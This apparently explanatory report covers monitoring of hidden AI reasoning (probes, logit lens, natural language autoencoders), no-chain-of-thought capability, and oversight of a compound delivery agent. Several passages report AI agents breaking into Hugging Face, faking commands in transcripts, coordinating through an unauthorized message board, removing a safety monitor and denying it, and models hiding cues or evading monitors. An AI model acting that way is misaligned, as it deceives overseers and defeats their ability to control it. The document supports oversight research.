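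Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes comparing architectures by their opaque serial depth, a proxy for how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting any of it into words. More loops increase this depth, and so does each word that a Coconut-style model skips.

### Comparing monitors

Ferreira and colleagues trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reason in text, to reason in hidden states, or to answer immediately. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020, and asked monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. The hints were correct, which made their influence harder to detect than that of wrong hints, because the model could have reached the correct answer on its own.

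They scored the monitors by AUROC, which is the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case in which the hint changed the answer than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table shows approximate averages. The text monitor is a language model trained for the task. For the two versions that reason in hidden states, it read a rough translation of those states into words. The probe read the model's internal states as the model gave its answer.

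| Version of the model | Monitor | Arithmetic | Commonsense questions | Commonsense, unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Text | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Text | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Text | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Moving the reasoning into hidden states barely reduced the monitors' performance on arithmetic, and written reasoning hadn't helped them much on commonsense questions even before the move. When a hint changed an arithmetic answer, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise, which gave the monitor an obvious clue. For commonsense questions the figures were 26% and 7%, because a model can find plausible support for almost any answer. When the researchers replaced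 the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from a random question, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

These models didn't use hints well at first. CODI's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when it got a correct hint, so the researchers trained all the versions to exploit hints. Earlier work had found that removing the hidden reasoning steps doesn't make such models worse at answering commonsense questions. The commonsense results may therefore reveal little about hidden reasoning that a model needs.

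Wang and colleagues ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight sets of tasks. A monitor checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged and relied on a cue, such as the user's guess. Extra loops made little difference on five of the sets, but on the other three they made the reasoning less informative when the model was told to hide the cue. The smaller model's score fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering.

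In one puzzle, the model had to match five philosophy chapters to five students. With four loops, it referred to the user's guess 22 times in its reasoning and wrote about how to reach the answer "without relying on their guess". With six loops it referred to the guess six times, and with eight it never did, though it gave the same answer. Changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning didn't explain the decline. But the extra loops may have made the model better at obeying the instruction to hide the guess, which wouldn't require any reasoning to move out of the text. The models' default is four loops, so the runs with more loops tested them outside their normal setting.

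In a comparison between different models, looping showed no general disadvantage. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 81.35% under ordinary instructions, while the models without loops averaged between 67.18% and 76.92%. The models had different training data, so this is weak evidence that looping is harmless. In a September 2026 post, however, Nick Kuhn and colleagues reported that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in the setting they studied.

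The two main studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ferreira and colleagues let some monitors read internal states and did not tell their models to hide anything. Wang and colleagues used monitors that read only text, and monitoring got worse only when the models were told to conceal. Hidden reasoning may therefore weaken monitoring only a little when a monitor has full access to a model that isn't hiding anything, and weaken it more in the cases that worry safety researchers most.

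Neither study settles why Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop to shorter and less informative written reasoning, which is sometimes empty. Much of the gap closed when the models were compared at matched reasoning lengths. Astra also followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time when that reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol, so the reassuring results from earlier models no longer hold. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause this increase in control, but it is still investigating what did. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, mostly on tasks it could do without writing out its reasoning.

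### Measuring what a model can do without writing

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning with a 50% time horizon like METR's, but they make the model answer immediately. They still measure task length by the known or estimated time a person would need. On competition mathematics, the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6 minutes. It warned that Astra's figure might be inflated because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

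*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader collection of 37 benchmarks, including puzzles, science questions and code. The instructions told Astra to give its answer as the very first token, and the records confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. The method fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

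Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the collection had too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range from about 13 minutes to far beyond any task in the collection. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This gave a horizon of 18.7 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly solved gave 9.2 minutes. Overall, they estimated a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. In an earlier paper, they had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

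A reader commenting on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* rejected the imaginary benchmarks and argued that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't fall smoothly as tasks get longer. The fitted curve supports this objection. With h at 18.7 minutes and b at about 0.55, it predicts that Astra would succeed on 26% of two-hour tasks, even though the calculation assumed Astra would fail every task of that length in the imaginary benchmarks. It also predicts that Astra would reach 80% success only on tasks of about a minute and a half or less.

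Astra's horizon also varied widely by task, from about 24 minutes on competition mathematics to 1.5 minutes on sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen, another number puzzle. Because a single figure for all tasks hides this variation, testing whether a model could plan a deception without writing it down would require tasks that resemble planning a deception.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought* shows the limits more clearly. In one question, the model had to recall the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and find the chemical element with that atomic number, all before writing anything. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When the model also had to identify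 the Danube from Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20%.

The post estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps and Sol two or three. People who know the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes, so a 30-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra can do everything a person can do in that time. But the post guesses that simple sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, takes at most three steps, while escaping human control would take many more.

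Astra's opaque serial depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth alone can't easily explain its progress. The post suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, and passes far more information between those attempts than a written word could. If that is right, limiting depth would be a poor safeguard by itself.

In another experiment, researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, and Astra's accuracy rose from 77% to about 90%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the model was probably using the extra positions in the text to do computation that a reader of the text could not see.

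### Probes

To train a probe, researchers record a model's internal states on labeled examples, such as answers marked by whether a hint changed them. In the simplest case, the probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels. A probe takes little compute to run and doesn't need the model to put anything into words.

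The probes in Ferreira and colleagues' study were among the best monitors for every version of the model, but some did much worse on unfamiliar data. The score of SIM-CoT's probe fell from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when the commonsense questions came from another dataset. A probe can only find the pattern it learned from its training examples, and an agent's most dangerous decision might not resemble any of them.

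A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop perfectly distinguished inputs with the leak from inputs without it. So did probes on the model before this training, when it couldn't yet have learned to exploit the leak, and probes that saw only the input. The probes were apparently detecting the leak itself rather than the model's use of it.

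Ferreira and colleagues avoided this mistake, because every question their monitors judged contained a hint. But a probe could still do well just by recognizing hard questions. The hints were correct and the fully trained models almost always followed them, so whether a hint changed the answer depended mostly on whether the model would have got the question wrong without it. On arithmetic, a text monitor scored about 0.87 even for the version of the model that wrote no reasoning, which suggests that difficulty accounts for part of the signal.

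### Reading hidden states as words

A method called the logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of a computation and applies the step the model normally uses at the end to choose its next word. This produces a list of the words closest to that state. In the problem about John's books, the lens might show "1200" after the first hidden step, which would be good evidence that the model had multiplied 3 by 400.

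For arithmetic, the lens often showed numbers from the correct calculation, and a text monitor trained on its output did almost as well as one that read written reasoning. For commonsense questions, the lens mostly produced unreadable fragments. A single word also poorly summarizes non-numerical reasoning. For example, "penalty" might appear whether a scheduler's plan is to avoid a penalty or to ignore one.

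SIM-CoT trains a model together with a decoder that translates its hidden states into whole reasoning steps, but this didn't make the model easier to monitor. On commonsense questions, the decoder began every translation with "People", whatever the hidden state. On arithmetic, its output was noisy and repetitive, and a monitor that read it did worse than one that used the logit lens.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce full descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbalizer to describe a model's internal numbers and a reconstructor to rebuild them from the description. If h is the original list, the pair learns to maximize

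cos(R(V(h)), h),

where V is the verbalizer, R is the reconstructor, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The descriptions became more informative during training, and AI agents that used them did better than baseline agents at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether the descriptions reveal when a model has knowledge it hasn't stated, was misled by a hint, or made something up without saying so. Results improved when the verbalizer received information from several layers and positions, and when changes were made to reduce false claims. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some fell with further training. A developer who kept training until the reconstructed numbers best matched the originals could therefore end up with a worse tool for finding deception.

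### Fluent descriptions can be false

The verbalizer is a speaker model whose interface message is a list of numbers that no person can read. It can write a convincing sentence about a hidden state for the same reason the delivery company's speaker model can write a convincing letter about parcel 14. It could also use the surrounding conversation to guess what a model is probably thinking, much as the reporter in the diamond vault could use the camera footage to answer.

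Being able to rebuild the numbers from a description doesn't show that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify a state while describing it wrongly. If only one parcel in the depot is late, "the late parcel for the customer who moved house" is enough to find it, even if the customer never moved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that reconstruction is still the main measure users of these tools apply, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that nothing in the training objective forces the descriptions to be faithful.

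*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this argument on 40 conversations. The true account of a hidden state beat accounts of other states in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent accounts of the same state with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The descriptions contained plenty of information about which conversation they came from but very little about whether a particular claim was true.

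*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to scoring only a single best guess. Suppose one description means that a number is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and another means that it has a 75% chance of being 0 and a 12.5% chance each of being −2 or 2. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the descriptions get the same score. The paper's method, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible states. In tests on three families of models, it kept the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of invented claims, but didn't eliminate them.

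A direct check of a description is whether it predicts what the model will do next. If the verbalizer reports that a scheduler gives ordinary customers low priority, the scheduler should delay the next ordinary customer's parcel. The test also needs a baseline language model that reads the same conversation but no hidden states. If the baseline predicts the behavior equally well, the description may have come from the conversation alone.

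Researchers can also change the scheduler's state. They could edit "low priority" to "high priority" in the description, have the reconstructor turn the edited text into numbers, and put those numbers back into the scheduler. They would first need to do the same with the unedited text, since imperfect reconstruction could change the decision by itself. If the scheduler delivers on time only with the edit, the phrase corresponds to something that can affect the choice. This wouldn't prove that "low priority" caused the original delay, because the edit may have introduced a consideration the scheduler wasn't using. Removing the suspected pattern from the original state would test that better.

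### From small models to general agents

Most of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Ferreira and colleagues used a model with 1 billion parameters, the Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion, and the model in Fatima's experiment is about a thousand times smaller. A result such as Fatima's is still relevant to larger models because it exposes a mistake that someone could make with a probe on any model. The AUROC figures probably don't transfer to larger models. A large model may represent ideas more consistently, which would help probes, or it may have more ways to reach the same decision, which would hinder them.

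None of the hidden-reasoning models in these comparisons had trained under pressure to fool the monitors. Ferreira and colleagues note that models can learn to evade probes as well as text monitors, and they do not settle whether hidden states would still expose a model's use of hints after reinforcement learning. Usually only the developers of the most capable models can run such tests on them, because outsiders can't access the internal states. OpenAI is studying monitors of this kind as an alternative to reading Astra's written reasoning.

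Some of these tools would transfer better than others to a decision module that isn't a language model. A probe works on any neural network, provided someone can label enough examples. The logit lens needs a vocabulary, which a planner trained on video or rewards wouldn't have. A verbalizer could in principle learn to describe such a planner's states, but many of the planner's concepts might have no ordinary English name. The training would also reward any wording that let the reconstructor recover the numbers. The delivery company's conventional scheduling program would be much easier to inspect, because the company could look up the penalty for parcel 14 directly.

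## What oversight and monitoring would have to cover

Looking up the penalty for parcel 14 would explain one late delivery, but to oversee the whole agent, the delivery company would need records from every point where information enters the agent, passes between its parts or leaves it. Suppose the company has replaced its scheduling program with a neural network that learned from experience, while a language model still writes to customers and answers their calls. The agent also keeps notes about customers from day to day and trades parcels with other carriers' agents.

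### What to record

The inputs are the easiest to record. They include orders, contract terms, traffic reports, the weather forecast and whatever customers write. The company should log them separately for the scheduler and the speaker model, because the two may receive different information. An investigator can rerun a decision from the saved inputs. The log would show that the scheduler had received parcel 14's address and contract status, but not which of them caused the delay.

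With the old program, the company could save the best few schedules and their scores, but the neural network may have no such list. The company can save the network's hidden states, run probes on them, or have a verbalizer describe them in words. A probe might detect that the scheduler is treating one village differently before the first parcel is late, but only if someone had thought to train one for that.

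If a letter gives the customer a false reason, the interface message can help show where the error arose. If the message mentioned the low penalty, the speaker model left out a reason it was given. If the message was only "parcel 14, two days late", the speaker model made up a reason. The log doesn't show information that the scheduler did not pass on, and after end-to-end training the words in the messages may no longer have their ordinary meaning.

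The company should keep what the customer heard from the speaker model, including sentences that an interruption cut short. This is the only record of the promises the agent made and the reasons it gave. OpenAI checks the speech in GPT-Live calls for unsafe content, but a polite sentence about high parcel volumes would pass because it contains none.

Actions matter most, because they affect customers whatever the agent says about them. The company can record van positions, parcel scans, refunds and account changes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a complete inventory of an agent's external actions is the foundation of its provider's compliance work. The records should come from equipment the agent can't write to, such as the vans' own trackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some of them found a way to display one command in their transcripts while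 running another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs of this kind, though the ones investigators saw were easily noticed tests.

Actions that look harmless one at a time can also form a harmful pattern. Any carrier might delay one parcel to a remote village, but delaying every parcel to that village for three months is a policy. OpenAI has a monitor for long-running agents that reviews the whole course of a task instead of one action at a time. The delivery company would need a similar monitor that covers months of routes.

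The agent's notes connect decisions made weeks apart. If the agent wrote "rarely complains" beside a customer's name in March, the note might help explain a delay in June. The company should keep every version of each note, with the time and the component that wrote it, because an agent that tidies its notes could otherwise erase part of the explanation. The company should also keep old versions of the scheduler, because what it learned when it was last retrained is in its weights and not in the notes.

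Messages to other agents are harder to capture, because agents may not keep to the approved channels. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorized shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it from separate test environments, according to Greenblatt, and an agent had built it in a shared software cache. Any place where two agents can both read and write can therefore become a channel, including the comments field on a parcel that two carriers share.

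Instructions can also weaken as agents pass them on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent with orders never to disable a safety monitor told a second agent to keep monitoring "as appropriate". The monitor then disappeared from the code, and the first agent denied removing it. OpenAI also found several cases of its monitored agents launching new deployments with monitoring turned off. Monitoring therefore has to cover anything an agent launches.

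These records are much more useful if the company can tell which ones belong to the same plan. It could give each plan a number and attach that number to the interface message, the letter and the route. Suppose that at 9:05 the scheduler moves a parcel's delivery from Thursday to Friday, and at 9:06 the speaker model promises Thursday. Without plan numbers, the company can't tell whether the speaker model misreported the current plan or correctly reported the old one. It would fix the first error by improving the speaker model, and the second by requiring every change of plan to trigger a new message.

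### Tests that change one part

Some tests need only the records. A program can extract each promised delivery date from the letters and calls and compare it with the parcel scans, but it has to follow whole conversations. Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy detector checked only the previous message, so it missed promises that players worked out over a long exchange. Similarly, a customer who asks "So Thursday, then?" and hears "Yes, after two" has received a promise that neither sentence contains in full. The test also can't show whether the reason given for a new date was true. The letter about parcel 14 would pass because the parcel arrived on the new date.

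The company can also save the schedule before and after each conversation. In games with Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and they logged Cicero's intents. They counted a player as persuaded if the player's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. By this measure, people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade each other and 8.6% of their attempts to persuade Cicero. These figures are approximate because the automatic detector had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. The same comparison would show the delivery company whether customers who complain get their parcels sooner.

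To find out what the agent's words depend on, an evaluator has to change something and run the agent again. Suppose the evaluator changes the reason in the interface message from a low penalty to a broken-down van. The speaker model's wording varies from run to run, so the evaluator needs several letters for each reason. If 14 of 20 letters blame high volumes when the reason is the low penalty, and 13 of 20 do when it is the van, the explanation barely depends on the reason supplied. The evaluator should also reword the message without changing its meaning and check that the reason stated in the letters stays the same.

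This tests only the speaker model. To test the whole chain, the evaluator gives the customer a service contract and reruns everything. If the schedule changes but the explanation doesn't, the interface message shows whether the scheduler failed to pass on the reason or the speaker model failed to use it. One correct explanation is weak evidence, because a speaker model that always gives a breakdown as the reason will be right whenever a van breaks down.

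The evaluator can also replace the speaker model with another language model or a form letter, and check whether the agent's actions change. If the speaker model only reports decisions, the schedule should stay the same at first. Later it may change for an innocent reason, because a friendlier letter gets different replies and the scheduler takes them into account. The evaluator can help separate these effects by giving both versions the same recorded replies. If the schedules still differ by more than they do between repeated runs with one speaker model, the speaker model is affecting the scheduler directly, perhaps through the shared notes. If they differ only with live customers, the speaker model is affecting the schedule through the customers' replies. Recorded replies soon stop fitting the new letters, so this test works best over a few exchanges.

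Replacing Cicero's messages with random ones, a test of this kind, barely changed the results. But only copies of Cicero were playing, so the test is weak evidence about how a change of speaker would affect people.

An agent may be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe when tested alone. Suppose the speaker model refuses to look up where a named person lives, and the scheduler answers questions about arrival times by listing the stops left on the route. Callers never talk to the scheduler, so neither part leaks anything by itself. Once the company connects them, the agent might read out a neighbor's address while explaining why a van is late. Testing the parts separately still helps find the cause of such a failure. OpenAI had testers probe the GPT-Live models without the surrounding safeguards, which showed how the models themselves behaved.

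The company would have to repeat the tests whenever it replaced either part. OpenAI can put a new reasoning model behind GPT-Live while callers still hear the same voice. Three speaker models and four schedulers make 12 combinations to test. Using a fixed set of cases that includes every past failure would make the results comparable, and adding some new cases each time would make it harder for developers to tune the agent to the test. A company that rents a model should also get the supplier to agree not to change the version without notice.

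An agent might also behave better during a test than in normal use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research suggesting that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently when they don't. Replays of real deliveries are probably harder to recognize as tests than invented cases. Comparing promises with parcel scans avoids much of the problem because it uses the agent's ordinary work.

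### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agent sends 10,000 messages, and 100 of them contain commitments it will break. The company uses a detector with a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.51, as Wongkamjan and colleagues reported for theirs. The detector catches 71 of the broken commitments and misses 29. Because only 51% of its flags are correct, about 68 of its 139 flags are false alarms. A reviewer therefore checks about two messages for each broken commitment found, which is manageable.

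Then the agent improves and breaks only 10 commitments in 10,000 messages. The detector still catches 71% of the broken commitments and wrongly flags about 0.7% of the honest messages.

| Broken commitments in 10,000 messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71 | 29 | 68 | 51% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 69 | 9% |
| 1 (average) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 69 | 1% |

The detector has not changed, but a reviewer now checks about 11 messages for each broken commitment found. To restore a precision of 51% with 10 broken commitments, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level, or about 7 in every 10,000 honest messages.

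The company also can't assume a published precision will apply to its own messages. The detector wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of the honest Diplomacy messages. At that false-alarm rate, if 10,000 messages contained 100 broken commitments, the precision would be about 64%.

The problem is worst for rare and serious failures. If an agent plans to escape human control in one task out of a million, nearly every alarm about it will be false, even if the monitor is very accurate. Reviewers who have dismissed 70 alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one. A second source of evidence helps if its errors differ from the monitor's. If checking van records ruled out 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the 69 false alarms in the table's second row would fall to about 7, and half of the remaining alarms would be real.

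Misses are harder to count, because reviewers don't normally read the messages the detector passes. In the first case, 29 of the 9,861 unflagged messages contain broken commitments. A random sample of 300 would include none of them about 41% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 less than 5% of the time. The company needs such samples to learn whether its detector still works, especially after it changes the speaker model and the letters start to sound different.

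### Cost, delay and privacy

If each message takes five minutes to check, checking all 10,000 would take 833 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the 139 flagged messages. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can take enough effort to undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works without much supervision.

Internal states take up a lot of storage. If the scheduler has 40 layers, each layer produces 2,560 two-byte numbers for every token, and a decision involves 1,000 tokens, then one decision takes up about 205 megabytes and 10,000 decisions take up about 2 terabytes. Ten thousand interface messages like the one about parcel 14 would take up less than a megabyte. The company could keep every interface message and action but save internal states only for a random sample of decisions and for those that a probe flags. The random sample matters because a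 probe flags only the patterns it has learned.

Checking an action before it happens delays it, but checking afterward may be too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works. The system can stop a conversation, but this doesn't undo any action that may already have finished. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The delivery company could make the agent wait before it issues a large refund but let it send routine letters immediately. A two-second check would hardly matter for a letter, but on a phone call it would bring back the silence that voice developers have worked to remove.

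Coverage can depend on technical details that the company's managers never see. According to the guide, OpenAI monitors requests to its Responses interface but can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer's program preserves the context in certain ways. This monitoring doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks do. Two delivery companies could therefore use the same model, but this monitoring could stop only one company's agent.

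Records that help investigators include addresses, voices and remarks such as "we're away until Friday", which a thief could also use. OpenAI took steps to remove personal details from users' recordings before testing GPT-Live on them. Protecting customers' privacy can also conflict with oversight. OpenAI warns that its alerts may not include a reason, including for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, and that they don't provide a complete audit history.

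The delivery company could delete call recordings after a few weeks and keep plan numbers, interface messages and parcel scans for longer, with codes in place of customers' names. A year later, it could still find that one village's parcels had always been late, but it could no longer check what the agent had told the people who called about them.

### Who answers for the whole

The parts of an agent may come from different companies. Suppose OpenAI supplies the language model, a logistics firm supplies the scheduler, and a software company combines them and sells the agent under its own name to a delivery company. If the agent gives a customer a false explanation, each firm can argue that its own part worked as intended.

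The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers (the organizations that use those systems). AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, explains that a model provider's compliance doesn't cover an agent that another company builds with the model, so the software company would probably be the provider of the whole agent. For high-risk systems, it would need written agreements with its suppliers about information and technical help.

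Most of the Act's obligations for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, and the EU has postponed those obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that only schedules parcels probably isn't high-risk. But Gardhouse and colleagues list employment management among the high-risk uses, so the same agent might become high-risk if the delivery company used it to manage its drivers.

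If the delivery company changed the agent's purpose in this way, it would become the provider. Under an amendment adopted in 2026, the original provider would have to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. This duty wouldn't apply if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A delivery company that adapted the system anyway would be responsible for an agent it might be unable to inspect.

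The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it doesn't clearly require deployers to use the oversight measures that providers specify. The software company could build a screen that shows every interface message next to the resulting letter, and the delivery company might never look at it. This reading is disputable because deployers have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. But even if the Act does require deployers to use these measures, the person assigned would need to know what to compare.

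One required feature is a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. In a divided agent, someone has to decide which parts of the system the button stops. If it stops only the speaker model, the vans continue on their routes and nobody answers the phone. If it stops only the scheduler, the speaker model may keep promising deliveries that no van will make. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that stopping or reversing an agent will always be technically feasible, because some actions can't be undone and the events that should trigger a stop are hard to specify in advance.

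In some high-risk uses, deployers also have to give affected people a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision. A speaker model could easily write one, but to know whether it was true, the deployer would need to test how the explanation changes when the actual causes of the decision change.

Other transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain their scope. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, under the guidelines, agents that deal with people should disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, even when several agents work together. The delivery company's customers would learn that they were talking to an AI that represents the company, but not whether that AI had made the decision or had access to the reason for it.

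A voluntary EU code of practice calls for developers of the most capable models to test them inside larger systems with tools. This is useful, but OpenAI can't test its voice model, GPT-Live, with every scheduler customers might connect to it. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, distinguishes delegation under one provider's control from interactions between organizations. OpenAI can compare both models' records when GPT-Live delegates to GPT-5.5, but when GPT-Live speaks for another firm's scheduler, each company may have only its own system's records.

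American rules offer less guidance on how the parts should work together. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to include security guidelines for single agents and groups of agents in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. ("Super Intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.) By late October 2026, the project page listed only a concept paper and a draft outline for predictive AI. Gardhouse and colleagues note that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI apply mainly to large developers. The laws may therefore not cover a small software company that combines two powerful models badly.

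OpenAI's response to its incidents comes closer to covering whole systems. For each category of work its agents launch, it plans to require a monitoring safety case, which is a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate. It also plans to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log misbehavior systematically and, ideally, have independent researchers conduct or review investigations of the most serious cases. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have to investigate serious incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement that they report the results.

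Gardhouse and colleagues call the general difficulty a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. Contracts could reduce it by naming one firm that holds the combined records, runs the tests and can stop every part of the agent. The software company is probably the best choice, because it designed the interface message and deals with both suppliers. But it would still need the logistics firm's permission to examine the scheduler and find out why parcel 14 was late.
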